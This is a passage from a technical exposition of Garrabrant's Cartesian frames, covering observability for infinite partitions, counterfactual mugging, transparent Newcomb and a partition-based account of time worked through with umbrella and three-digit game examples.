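A second problem concerned partitions with more than two parts. Garrabrant's induction merges S₁ and S₂ into one part, which requires the frame from assuming "S₁ or S₂" to match the product of the frames from assuming each. He had written that the two were isomorphic, meaning identical up to the names of rows and columns. Kumar pointed out that they can't be, because they have different numbers of options. For the informed frame, with rain as S₁ and sun as S₂, assuming "rain or sun" leaves four options, while the product has 16. Garrabrant changed the claim to equivalence.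 Kumar wasn't convinced of that either until he proved it, again with Shah's help, for any two observable properties that don't overlap. The proof applies the theory to only the worlds in S₁ or S₂.

The other gaps involve agents without options. The null frame, which has no options and no environments, passes the product test but fails the explicit team test for any partition into two or more parts. The tensor of two null frames has no options but has one environment, because there is exactly one pair of functions between empty sets and it satisfies the equation trivially. Kumar confirmed that the team definitions work once they include an exception for agents without options, which *Cartesian Frames Definitions* includes only for the last pair of definitions.

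Garrabrant's argument from externalising to the product also omits parts of V that never occur in the table. If W contained snowy worlds but no cell of the table did, the argument would produce a game for rain and a game for sun but none for snow. Kumar suggested giving each missing part a frame with one option and no columns. This works because such a frame contains no worlds outside the part, and including it in a product changes nothing. Garrabrant also restricted the theorem to non-empty W after Kumar found that the first two definitions could disagree when there are no worlds.

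Kumar has also formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step checks). He mentioned this in the discussion during a later talk by Garrabrant, transcribed in *Finite Factored Sets*. Several of the gaps he reported involve empty cases, which are easy to overlook on paper but must be handled before a proof assistant will accept the proof. At least part of the theory has therefore been machine-checked, though it is uncertain whether this covers every link between the eight definitions.

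## Where the equivalence stops: infinite partitions, approximate observation and partial distinctions

Garrabrant proved his eight definitions equivalent for partitions with finitely many parts. He expected infinite partitions to have a good theory too, but did not work it out. His proof nests conditional policies inside one another, starting from the innermost, and an infinite list of instructions has no innermost policy. With infinitely many parts, the same agent can satisfy some of the definitions but not others.

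### An agent with a finite list of exceptions

Suppose that the environment picks a natural number n, and the agent must settle in advance whether it will answer 0 or 1 to each number. It can store only a default answer and a finite list of exceptions, so its options are the sequences of 0s and 1s that eventually stop changing. If the agent chooses the sequence a, the resulting world is the pair (n, aₙ), which records the number and the answer. Here are the answers in three of its rows, followed by a row that it lacks:

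| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Later numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for the number 2 only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating (not an option) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 if odd, 0 if even |

Let Sₙ be the set of the two worlds in which the number is n. The agent can observe each Sₙ on its own. Given two options a and b, the sequence that copies a at n and b everywhere else differs from b in at most one place, so it also eventually stops changing and is one of the agent's options. The agent therefore observes the whole partition into S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, under the definition that checks each part of a partition separately.

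Under the conditional-policy definition, it does not. If "always 0" is assigned to every even number and "always 1" to every odd number, only the alternating sequence carries out the assignment, and the agent doesn't have that sequence.

The "assuming" definition, which rebuilds the frame as a product, also fails. Assuming Sₙ leaves one column, with the worlds (n, 0) and (n, 1). The product lets the agent choose between these separately for every n, so it has a row for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, which makes uncountably many rows. The agent in the original frame has only countably many options, and merging duplicates can't make the two frames match. Internalising and then externalising the number gives the same table, with too many rows.

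This agent also can't observe whether the number is even, because that would require the same alternating row. It can observe a property of the number only if the property holds for finitely many numbers or fails for finitely many. One of Garrabrant's suggestions for future work was to extend observability from partitions to sigma-algebras, the families of sets used in probability theory, which must contain every countable union of their members. The properties this agent can observe don't form such a family, because it can observe whether the number is any particular even number but not whether it is even.

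Giving the agent every sequence satisfies the conditional-policy definition and both product definitions, but it creates a new problem for the team, which would have one member for each number to decide the answer to that number. If we extend the tensor to infinitely many members in the obvious way, a column of the team's table is any rule that gives each member one of its own columns, depending on what the others do, and keeps all the members in the same world. One such rule makes the number 0 if infinitely many members choose the answer 1, and makes it 1 otherwise. No single member can change whether infinitely many members choose 1, so the number is fixed for each of them, but the team as a whole can change it. The column therefore contains worlds with both numbers, so by the column lemma the team can't observe either number.

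An agent with every sequence thus passes the product test but fails this version of the team test. Removing such columns might repair the team test. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions a variant of the tensor that removes some "spurious" environments, though Garrabrant developed it for pairs of frames.

### Approximate observation and counterfactual mugging

Even for finite partitions, the equivalence holds only for exact observation. When observation is not exact, Garrabrant preferred the updateless reading, which corresponds to the team, to the updateful one, which corresponds to the product.

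His reason was that it makes sense to speak of a team member with only a very small effect on the worlds outside its part. The product has no intermediate case, because one either deletes a column or keeps it.

Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* is a good test case. Omega, a trustworthy being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. As a frame, with your policy as the rows, the problem looks like this:

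| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Heads, gain $10,000 | Tails, lose $100 |
| Refuse if asked | Heads, gain nothing | Tails, lose nothing |

This is the blind umbrella frame with new labels. Neither column mixes heads with tails, so the column lemma doesn't rule out observing the coin. But no row implements the conditional policy "if heads, do what paying does, and otherwise do what refusing does". Such a row would gain $10,000 on heads and lose nothing on tails. The coin is therefore not observable, even though Omega tells you how it landed.

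Decision theories divide in the same way. According to the LessWrong Wiki entry *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory recommends refusing because it counts only what your choice can cause, and once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing. Updateless decision theory recommends paying because your decision can influence both the heads and tails branches. Someone who refuses looks only at the tails column, as if the agent had observed the coin, but in Garrabrant's sense the agent hasn't. A frame has no payoffs, so it can't settle which advice is right.

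### One heads column in a hundred

In a variant of this example, if the coin lands heads, Omega draws a number from 1 to 100, and the resulting world includes that number. Omega consults your policy only if it draws 1, and gives you nothing if it draws any other number.

| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 to 100 (99 columns) | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Gain $10,000 | Gain nothing | Lose $100 |
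| Refuse if asked | Gain nothing | Gain nothing | Lose nothing |

If Omega never consulted your policy, the two rows would agree in every heads column and you could observe the coin exactly. A single heads column where they disagree prevents this, because no row gains $10,000 in that column and loses nothing on tails. The exact definition therefore doesn't distinguish this case from Nesov's original, and you can't observe the coin in either.

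In the updateless reading, the two cases differ because the part of you that decides what to do on tails affects 1 heads column in 100, whereas in the original it affected every heads column. In the updateful reading, learning that the coin landed tails removes the heads columns and leaves a single column in which you either lose $100 or lose nothing. That column is the same whether Omega consults your policy always, once in a hundred times or never, so you can't tell from it how close you came to observing the coin.

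Garrabrant's argument supports only the general form of the team definition. The explicit form in *Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives each member only constant columns outside its part, so the tails member has no effect on heads by construction, and the influence we wanted to measure is again lost. To measure it, we have to keep the original columns and relax the condition that the member be powerless in them.

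A defender of the updateful reading could appeal to approximate observation, but the difficulty comes from what your choice does on heads, and lowering the weight of heads doesn't measure that. People who reason with probabilities often approximate observation. After an unreliable weather report, they give the sunny columns less weight instead of deleting them, which works well when the report might be wrong. Omega's report is reliable, so the heads columns would get a weight of zero however often Omega consulted your policy.

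### What a measure of closeness would need

Counting columns is only a rough stand-in for a measure. If the worlds didn't record which number Omega drew, the 99 columns where it ignores your policy would be duplicates. Once they were merged, the tails part of you would affect 1 in 2 heads columns, although nothing about Omega had changed. A proper measure would need a probability distribution over the environment, giving each column a weight, with the weights of merged columns added together.

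With such weights, one could measure a member's influence outside S by taking each pair of its options and adding up the weights of the columns where the first option leads outside S and the second leads to a different world. The largest total is the member's influence. If we count only the heads columns and weight them equally, the tails part has an influence of 1 in the original problem and 1/100 in the weakened one.

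A graded version of influence would still need a distance between worlds as well as weights. The graded version of control in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* needs only probabilities, because control depends on whether the world lies in S. Influence depends on whether two worlds are the same, so without a distance even the smallest difference would count in full, as with the prime-testing machine's waste heat.

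The right distance may depend on what the agent wants. In the weakened problem, a 1 in 100 chance of $10,000 is worth $100 on average, which is what paying costs on tails. Before the coin toss, the policy of paying breaks even. If Omega consulted your policy for two numbers in a hundred, paying would be profitable. The tails part of you affects the outcome in only 1 in 100 of the heads cases, but that influence matters as much in money as everything it does on tails. An agent that ignored it could end up worse off. Garrabrant left probabilities and utilities out of the theory, and a useful measure of approximate observation seems to need something of each.

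### A box that depends on what you would do

In counterfactual mugging, observation fails because a row is missing. A related puzzle, transparent Newcomb, fails the column lemma. As *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes it, you enter a room with two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other is transparent and contains either $1 million or nothing. A perfect predictor has already worked out what you would do if you saw the million. It put the million in the transparent box if you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

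A policy has to cover both a full box and an empty one, so there are four rows. The predictor follows a fixed rule, so there is only one column:

| Your policy | The only column |
|---|---|
| Always take only the transparent box | Full, gain $1,000,000 |
| Take only the transparent box if it is full, both if it is empty | Full, gain $1,000,000 |
| Take both if the transparent box is full, only that box if it is empty | Empty, gain nothing |
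| Always take both | Empty, gain $1,000 |

The column contains worlds with a full box and worlds with an empty one, so by the column lemma the agent can't observe the contents, and giving it more options wouldn't change that. The agent can ensure that the box is full by being disposed to leave the $1,000 behind, and can prevent it by being disposed to take both, so it controls what is in the box. The world in which the agent sees the million and takes both boxes never occurs.

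The same post reconsiders an approach to the puzzle that required you to forget having seen the full box. In the frame, you have nothing to forget, because what you see depends on your policy. You can see the million, but seeing it doesn't count as an observation you could base that policy on.

One can weaken this predictor too. Suppose there are 100 columns, and the box is full in 50 of them and empty in 49, whatever your policy. In the last column, the predictor fills the box according to your policy as before, so only that column is mixed. Assuming that the box is full deletes the mixed column, and so does assuming that it is empty, so the product of the two resulting games doesn't include the predictor. In the updateless reading, the part of you that decides what to do with a full box has no effect in the 49 columns with an empty box, but it can still empty the box in the mixed column.

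### Telling rain from sun without observing either

An agent may also fail to observe a property because it has no reliable response to borderline cases. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines a weaker ability that allows for this, although Garrabrant did not use it in the rest of the series. Let S and T be two properties with no world in common. The agent can distinguish S from T if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option a such that, in every column e,

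- a · e equals either a₀ · e or a₁ · e,
- if a · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, and
- if a · e is in T, then it equals a₁ · e.

If S and T together make up all of W, this is the same as observing S. If they leave some worlds out, the agent may follow either option in those worlds.

For example, add cloudy weather to the umbrella example and give the agent five options:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
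|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Umbrella | Umbrella | Umbrella |
| Carry unless it is sunny | Umbrella | Umbrella | None |
| Carry unless it rains | None | Umbrella | Umbrella |
| Carry only if it is cloudy | None | Umbrella | None |
| Never carry | None | None | None |

The agent can't observe rain, sun or cloud, because it has no option to carry the umbrella only in rain, only in sun, or in everything except cloud. But it can distinguish rain from sun. If a₀ and a₁ are both "never carry", a can be "never carry" too. Otherwise, the agent carries the umbrella under cloud in at least one of them, so it may also do so in a. It does so in all of the first four rows, which cover every combination of umbrella or none in rain and in sun, so one of those rows can serve as a.

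A weaker version of the column lemma holds here, in which no column can contain both a world in S and a world in T. Suppose one did, with a₀ · e in T and a₁ · e in S. The option a has to copy either a₀ or a₁. If it copies a₀, the result is in T, where it should have copied a₁. If it copies a₁, the result is in S, where it should have copied a₀. Transparent Newcomb's single column contains both worlds where the box is full and worlds where it is empty, so the agent can't tell them apart even in this weaker sense.

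However, a column may contain both worlds in S and worlds in neither S nor T, so the agent can have some influence over what it distinguishes. But if the agent can ensure S, every column contains a world in S, so no column can contain a world in T. An agent can therefore distinguish a property it can ensure only from properties that never hold.

### Policies without sudden jumps

Garrabrant also suggested restricting which conditional policies an agent must be able to carry out, for example to continuous ones, and thought that such restrictions might make more sense for distinguishing than for observing. Suppose the agent is a thermostat that picks a continuous function from temperatures to heater settings, both between 0 and 1. The environment picks the temperature, and the resulting world consists of the temperature and the setting. The agent can't observe whether the temperature is below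 0.5, because it would have to be able to carry out the policy "full heat below 0.5, no heat from 0.5 up", which isn't continuous. But it can respond very differently at 0.4 and 0.6 by turning the heater down gradually in between.

Garrabrant's definition of distinguishing doesn't quite cover this case, because it requires the agent to copy one of the two original options even in the gap. The heater would then have to be fully on or fully off at every temperature, and the jump would return. Without that requirement, the agent can combine any two continuous policies by following one up to 0.4 and the other from 0.6, and blending them continuously in between.

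Garrabrant's intended application was game theory, where he wanted to model two players who each choose a probability while knowing the probability the other chose. With unrestricted policies, this can lead to a contradiction. For example, if each player shows heads or tails, and the first always matches the second while the second always does the opposite of the first, no pair of choices fits both policies. But if each player chooses a probability of heads, the first can set p = q and the second q = 1 − p, and both policies hold when each probability is one half. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any two continuous policies of this kind have at least one such solution, so players restricted to continuous policies can respond to each other's choices without contradiction.

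## November 2020: time as a sequence of finer partitions

A frame that covers a whole year doesn't represent what the agent learns during the year. The weather report of 2 January, for example, isn't observable in that frame, although intuitively it becomes observable later. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last of Garrabrant's twelve posts, defines "later" using only the year-long frame and a partition of its worlds.

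### Moments as partitions

If each world in W is a complete history, then each moment gives a partition of W. Two histories are in the same part exactly when they agree on everything up to that moment. Histories that have diverged stay in different parts, so the partition for a later moment refines the partition for an earlier one.

A sequence of times is a list of partitions T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, each a refinement of the one before. The first, T₀, has W as its only part, because nothing has happened yet. In the last, Tₙ, each part contains exactly one history.

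To find the agent's position at time T, Garrabrant externalises T. This transfers control over which part of T results from the agent to the environment, and leaves the agent with a plan for each case. He then defines V as observable in C after time T if V is observable in the frame produced by externalising T in C.

Both V and T are partitions of the same W, and the definition doesn't require T to have settled V.

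### Three digits chosen in turn

In Garrabrant's example, two players produce a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe sees it and chooses the second, and Yosef sees that and chooses the third. The eight possible numbers are the worlds. Zoe has four strategies, since she can choose 0, choose 1, copy Yosef's first digit or do the opposite. Yosef has eight, because he picks a first digit and then one of four ways to respond to Zoe:

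| Yosef's first digit, then third | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then opposite of Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then opposite of Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

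Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame. If Zoe copies him, her column contains 000, 001, 110 and 111. It therefore includes both values of her digit, which can't happen for an observable digit, by the column lemma. Yosef still couldn't observe the digit if Zoe ignored him and always chose a fixed digit. He would need a row that starts with 0 if she chooses 0 and with 1 if she chooses 1, but he has to move first, so he has no such row.

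Yet he can clearly use her digit when he chooses the third one. To express this, let T₁ be the partition by first digit, and externalise it. Two of Yosef's options belong to the same group if they lead to the same first digit whatever Zoe does, so the top four rows form one group and the bottom four another. The environment now picks the group as well as Zoe's strategy, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 columns. Each column fixes the first two digits:

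| | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit 0 | 00 | 01 | 00 | 01 |
| First digit 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

Each opening occurs in two columns, which are duplicates. For instance, once the first digit is 0, Zoe does the same thing whether her policy is to copy it or always to choose 0. Merging duplicates leaves four columns, one for each opening.

Yosef's options are now plans that name one row from the top group and one from the bottom group. There are 4 × 4 = 16 of them, and they amount to the 16 ways of making the third digit depend on the first two. Here are four:

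| Third digit | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| Copy the second | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| Copy the first | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| 1 only after 11 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 111 |

Yosef can choose the entry in each column independently, so he can carry out any policy conditional on the opening. The second digit is therefore observable after time T₁.

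Yosef's options increase from 8 to 16 when he gives up control of the first digit. He could already make the third digit depend on the first, but many of the resulting plans were duplicates. A full plan for the game names a first digit, and also a third digit for each of the four openings, which makes 2 × 16 = 32 plans. If the plan starts with 0, its entries for the openings 10 and 11 are never used, so each row of the original table stands for four full plans. Once the environment chooses the first digit, all four entries matter, so the 16 plans for the third digit are distinct.

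### Counting what Yosef controls and observes

The game has four moments: the start (T₀) and after the first, second and third digits (T₁, T₂ and T₃). Externalising T₀ changes nothing, because T₀ has only one part and every row leads to it. T₃ separates all eight numbers. Yosef's eight original rows all differ, so externalising T₃ puts each in its own group and leaves only one possible plan. He becomes a bystander with one row and eight columns.

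W has 2⁸ = 256 subsets. At each moment, Yosef controls and observes the following numbers of them:

| Moment | Rows × columns | Controls | Observes | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ | 8 × 4 | 162 | 2 | Controlled | Neither | Controlled |
| T₁ | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 | Observed | Observed | Controlled |
| T₂ | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 | Observed | Observed | Controlled |
| T₃ | 1 × 8 | 0 | 256 | Observed | Observed | Observed |

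To derive the figure of 162, we first pair the histories that start with 0 by their opening: {000, 001} and {010, 011}. Each of Yosef's top four rows contains one history from each pair. A set S contains such a row if it includes at least one history from each pair. This holds for 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 possible intersections of S with this half of W, and fails for the other 7.

The same holds for the histories that start with 1. Yosef can't ensure S if S fails in both halves, which rules out 7 × 7 = 49 sets. By the same argument applied to complements, he can't prevent 49 sets. The two groups share 2 × 2 = 4 sets, which contain all of one pair and none of the other in each half. That leaves 256 − 49 − 49 + 4 = 162 sets that he can both ensure and prevent.

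At T₁ each column is a single pair, and every row takes one history from each of the four pairs. To control S, Yosef needs one row inside it and another outside it, so S must contain exactly one history from each pair. There are 2⁴ = 16 such sets. An observable set must be a union of pairs, and there are also 16 of those.

At T₀, by contrast, the columns overlap enough that every set except the empty set and W splits at least one of them.

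### Observable after, but not yet decided

The frames for T₁ and T₂ are identical. T₂ separates histories by their first two digits, but Yosef affects only the first of these, because only Zoe moved between the two moments. Externalising T₂ therefore puts his options into the same two groups as before.

As a result, the second digit already counts as observable after T₁, although Zoe hasn't chosen it yet. This makes sense only if "observable after T" refers to the decisions the agent still has to make after T. All of Yosef's remaining decisions can depend on Zoe's digit, because his next decision comes after hers. The definition doesn't imply that he could know the digit at T₁.

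An extra move for Yosef would separate the two moments. Suppose he chooses the first digit and then the second, Zoe chooses the third, and he chooses the fourth. Zoe's digit isn't observable after the first digit, because Yosef still has to choose the second without knowing hers. It becomes observable after the second digit, which is again before she moves.

Conversely, something may already have happened without being observable. Garrabrant used an example of this, the blind umbrella frame, to correct Rohin Shah's suggestion that externalising a partition always makes it observable. Let T₁ be the partition by weather, so that it rains or shines first and the agent then decides about the umbrella without looking. Externalising the weather doesn't change the frame, so rain remains unobservable after it has begun.

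To capture the everyday sense of "has observed V by time T", one could require both that T has settled V and that V is observable after T. Yosef would then observe the second digit at T₂ but not at T₁, and the blind agent would not observe the rain. The first condition depends only on the partitions, so it can distinguish T₁ from T₂ even though their frames are the same.

### Each later agent is part of the earlier one

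Garrabrant proves that, of the frames for two successive times, one is what he calls a multiplicative subagent of the other. Suppose three choices x, y and z together determine the world. If one agent makes x and y and another makes only x, the second is a multiplicative subagent of the first. In the first agent's table, the rows are pairs (x, y) and the columns are the values of z. In the second agent's table, the rows are the values of x and the columns are pairs (y, z), since y is now part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sales department as a subagent of its corporation.

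For Yosef at T₀ and T₁, x is the plan for the third digit, which has 16 possibilities, y is the first digit, which has 2, and z is Zoe's strategy, which has 4. The pairs (x, y) are the 32 full plans, which reduce to the 8 rows of the original frame. If y moves to the environment, the table has 16 rows and 8 columns, and the columns reduce to 4.

The general proof makes the same split. Let V be the partition for an earlier time and U the partition for a later one. Rows that lead to the same part of U in every column also lead to the same part of V, so the groups for U subdivide the groups for V. The earlier agent has to name one row from each large group. One can divide this task in two:

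- y names a small group within each large group, and
- x names a row within each small group.

Together, x and y determine a row for every large group. Every earlier plan arises this way, because one can choose y to specify the small groups that contain the plan's rows, and x to specify those rows. The later agent has only x, so it is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier one.

It follows that an agent can't gain control as time passes. If the later agent can ensure S, it has some x that keeps the world in S for every y and every z. The earlier agent can choose the same x with any y, and this will also keep the world in S. The argument for preventing S is the same.

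Observation changes in the opposite direction, so whatever the agent observes at the earlier time V, it also observes at the later time U. Let S be observable at V, and let p and q be two of the later agent's plans. We need a plan r that matches p inside S and q outside it, and we can build r one small group at a time.

1. For a small group b, p and q each name a row, p(b) and q(b). The earlier agent has a plan that uses p(b) for the large group containing b, and another that uses q(b) there.
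2. Since S is observable at the earlier time, that agent also has a plan that copies the first of these inside S and the second outside it. Let r(b) be the row this plan uses for the large group.
3. In each column, r(b) leads to the same world as either p(b) or q(b). Those two worlds lie in the same part of U, because p(b) and q(b) are both in b. So r(b) leads to that part as well, and it belongs to b.

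The last step is what makes r a legitimate plan for the later agent, which may only name rows from the group in question.

Three of the umbrella frames from earlier form a sequence of this kind. Start with the all-powerful agent, and let it fix the weather first and the umbrella second. Externalising the weather gives the informed frame, and externalising everything gives the bystander:

| Moment | Frame | Controls | Observes |
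|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All-powerful | 14 | 2 |
| After the weather | Informed | 4 | 4 |
| After the umbrella | Bystander | 0 | 16 |

Garrabrant compares the passage of time to a ritual in which the agent gives up control and gains the ability to act on conditions. The theorems support a weaker statement, because an agent can give up control and get nothing back. Suppose that an agent can make it rain, make the sun shine or leave the weather alone, and must then decide about the umbrella without looking outside:

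| | Naturally rain | Naturally sun |
|---|---|---|
| Make rain, umbrella | ur | ur |
| Make rain, none | nr | nr |
| Make sun, umbrella | us | us |
| Make sun, none | ns | ns |
| Leave it, umbrella | ur | us |
| Leave it, none | nr | ns |

At the start, this agent can bring about any of the four worlds, so it controls 14 sets and observes only the empty set and W. After its choice about the weather, it controls only the 2 sets that correspond to having or not having an umbrella, and it still observes only the empty set and W. The agent can base its umbrella choice on which of the three weather choices it made, but if it left the weather alone, it doesn't know whether it is raining.

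The theorems also hold for every sequence of finer partitions, including one that settles Yosef's third digit before his first, so the modeller has to supply the order.

### An agent from now on, or an agent for a moment

The frame for T₁ represents Yosef from T₁ until the end of the game. Garrabrant thinks this is the more natural way to model an agent that persists through time, but he also describes how to get single time-slices. Each later agent is part of the earlier one, and he calls the rest of the earlier agent the later agent's sister. The sister makes the choices between the two times, and its environment includes the later agent.

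In the first slice, Yosef chooses only the first digit. The environment consists of Zoe's 4 strategies and the later Yosef's 16 plans, which gives 64 columns, 16 of them distinct. The second slice covers Zoe's move, when Yosef does nothing, so the agent is a bystander with a single row. In the third slice, Yosef picks the last digit, and the frame is the same as the one for T₂.

| Slice | Controls | Observes |
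|---|---|---|
| First digit | 2 | 2 |
| Zoe's move | 0 | 256 |
| Third digit | 16 | 16 |

Neither column changes in only one direction, so the two theorems fail for slices. A slice may have no decisions to make at one moment and many at the next. By contrast, the agent from a given moment onward has all its later decisions, and each step can only remove some of them.

### The rival view, in which worlds disappear

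One could also represent the passage of time by eliminating worlds, so that each moment corresponds to a smaller subset of W containing the histories that are still possible. Garrabrant calls this the additive or updateful view. In his own multiplicative or updateless view, every frame includes all the histories, and the only change over time is that more of them are distinguished from one another.

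In 2021, Garrabrant and colleagues used additive subagents to compare an agent before and after it makes a commitment. The committed agent has fewer options and counts as a subagent of the uncommitted one. If Yosef commits to a first digit of 0, he keeps only the top four rows of his table, whereas externalising the digit gave him 16.

Suppose that the game actually produces 010. When Yosef picks 0, the additive view deletes the bottom four rows. Zoe's four columns reduce to two, and the result has the same form as the informed umbrella frame. When Zoe picks 1, the view deletes the columns in which she would have picked 0. Only 010 and 011 are left, and Yosef's last move deletes one of those. If we continue to count subsets of all eight histories, so that each deleted history can be in a set or out of it, the numbers compare as follows:

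| Moment | Controls, worlds kept | Controls, worlds deleted | Observes, worlds kept | Observes, worlds deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ | 162 | 162 | 2 | 2 |
| T₁ | 16 | 64 | 16 | 64 |
| T₂ | 16 | 128 | 16 | 128 |
| T₃ | 0 | 0 | 256 | 256 |

With deletion, Yosef's control rises from 64 sets to 128 when Zoe moves. Before her move he can't ensure that the number is 010, and afterwards he can. Her move removes columns, which never reduces his control and may increase it, whereas his own moves remove rows. The additive view therefore combines two operations with opposite effects on control. If we keep all the histories, Yosef can never ensure 010 on his own. The most he can ensure at T₂ is that the third digit is 0 if the first two are 01.

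Anyone who asks what Yosef can still do, given what has happened, will probably prefer the additive answer. Garrabrant considers the multiplicative view better motivated, in line with his preference for the team definition of observation. The two views differ on counterfactual mugging, whose frame has the same form as the blind umbrella frame. In the multiplicative view, externalising the coin toss leaves that frame unchanged, so the agent still has both columns to consider after the toss. In the additive view, the heads column is removed if the coin lands tails, so the agent no longer has a reason to pay.

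### Learning later and describing less

An agent can observe more at a later time or under a coarser description of the world. Garrabrant suspected that one definition might cover both cases. A commenter on *Time in Cartesian Frames* tested this idea with the example of the machine that heats up when it works out whether a number is prime.

The commenter changes every cold world into the corresponding hot one instead of deleting the temperature from the description. This has the same effect and keeps both frames over the same set W, so they can be compared. Primality is observable in the heated frame but not in the original. The heated table contains only four different worlds, while the original contains all eight. Externalising a partition never removes a world from the table, because every original row still appears in some plan. The result therefore has eight worlds whichever partition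 we externalise, so it can't be equivalent to the heated frame.

This rules out treating coarsening as a kind of waiting. It leaves open whether the machine can come to observe primality by waiting, and for a suitable moment it can. Let T separate histories according to whether the machine runs hot and, if it stays cold, which answer it gives. The four hot strategies form one group, and each of the two cold strategies forms a group of its own. Externalising T gives a table with four rows:

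| | Hot, prime | Hot, nonprime | Cold, says "prime" | Cold, says "nonprime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both cases | PAH | NAH | PAC or NIC | PIC or NAC |
| Wrong in both cases | PIH | NIH | PAC or NIC | PIC or NAC |
| Say "prime" | PAH | NIH | PAC or NIC | PIC or NAC |
| Say "nonprime" | PIH | NAH | PAC or NIC | PIC or NAC |

Each of the last two columns stands for a pair of constant columns, one for a prime number and one for a nonprime. The machine can observe primality after T because it has every combination of answers in the hot columns and no influence in the cold ones. A coarse description makes primality observable by leaving out the heat from computing. Here the description includes the heat, but the machine decided before T whether to compute.

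### Time without a list of moments

Garrabrant called his treatment of time his favourite "at the moment" but was unsure it was the right one. He sketched an alternative that doesn't begin with a sequence of times. It considers all pairs of partitions (U, V) such that some subagent could choose which part of U results while observing V. Coarser partitions are easier to choose and to observe, so the interesting pairs are those where neither U nor V could be made finer without making the other coarser. These pairs form a Pareto frontier, which Garrabrant thought looked a lot like time.

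Yosef's frontier includes at least these pairs:

| Chooses | Observes |
|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | Nothing |
| Digit 3 | Digits 1 and 2 |
| Nothing | Everything |

The rows match the distinct frames in the sequence from T₀ to T₃. T₁ and T₂ share a row because the frontier does not include a moment at which only Zoe acts.

A commenter asked whether "could choose U" meant that the subagent controls each part of U or only that it can ensure each part. The two readings differ only when U has a single part. If U has two or more parts, an agent that can ensure each part can also prevent it by ensuring a different one. If U has a single part, that part is W, which no agent can prevent. So if choosing U required control, no agent could choose this partition, and the table would lose its last row.

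Garrabrant also hoped frames would help with what he called logical time. In a puzzle known as "agent simulates predictor", an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action, and then has to act. Its choice helps determine whether it receives the proof. He wanted to say that the agent's decision about what to do on seeing the proof comes before the proof in logical time, although it happens later in clock time.

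Transparent Newcomb, the puzzle of the predictor and the two boxes, has the same structure and is small enough to work out. Its frame has a single column, in which your policy determines whether the transparent box is full. Externalising the contents puts the two policies that lead to a full box in one group and the two that lead to an empty box in another. After merging duplicates, we get

| | Full | Empty |
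|---|---|---|
| If empty, take only the transparent box | Gain $1,000,000 | Gain nothing |
| If empty, take both | Gain $1,000,000 | Gain $1,000 |

The box's contents are now observable. You still have a choice if the box is empty, but not if it is full. The earlier agent, which exists before the predictor fills the box, makes the decision about a full box, although you would carry it out only after seeing the money.

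## 2021: a different definition of observing, and a verdict on time

Garrabrant ended his 2020 posts unsure whether he had treated time in the right way. By August 2021 he had a second theory, finite factored sets, which he thought gave a worthwhile account of time, whereas "the Cartesian frame paradigm mostly fails at this goal". He repeated the sentence word for word a month later in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021). In the same passage, he wrote that factored sets have many of the benefits of frames, and he offered a new definition of observation in terms of factored sets.

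### The reasons Garrabrant gave

The paper doesn't explain where frames go wrong about time. The closest explanation is in a podcast interview, AXRP episode 9, recorded before the paper came out. Garrabrant said he had wanted frames to make time derived instead of primitive, but finished the work dissatisfied because the function from A × E to W "was itself derived, but not treated that way".

A frame starts with that function, which requires two assumptions. The first is that each pair of an option and an environment leads to exactly one world. The second is that the pairs form a product, so one can change the agent's option without changing the environment, or the reverse. Garrabrant wanted to state the second assumption as a condition that a situation might or might not meet. His attempts led to orthogonality, the central notion of factored sets.

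This complaint is about the foundations of frames, whether or not they are used to define time. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), a preamble to the new theory, is more specific about what a theory of time should do. An agent chooses an action by modelling its consequences, so the consequences seem to come before the choice as well as after it. The preamble proposes to break this loop by separating an abstract model of the consequences, which comes before the choice, from the consequences themselves. The theory must then allow a coarse version of something to come at a different time from the detailed version.

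The preamble makes this demand of Pearl's causal diagrams. In those diagrams, a coarse variable is a function of a detailed one, so the arrow would naturally run from detailed to coarse, which is the wrong direction. The preamble doesn't discuss frames, but the commenter's argument about the prime-testing machine suggests that frames would have trouble too. Coarsening a description can change which worlds occur in a table, but externalising a partition never does, so coarsening can't be reduced to externalising. Frames therefore have levels of description and moments, but no relation of "before" between a coarse description of a thing and a detailed one.

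### Any nested chain satisfies the theorems

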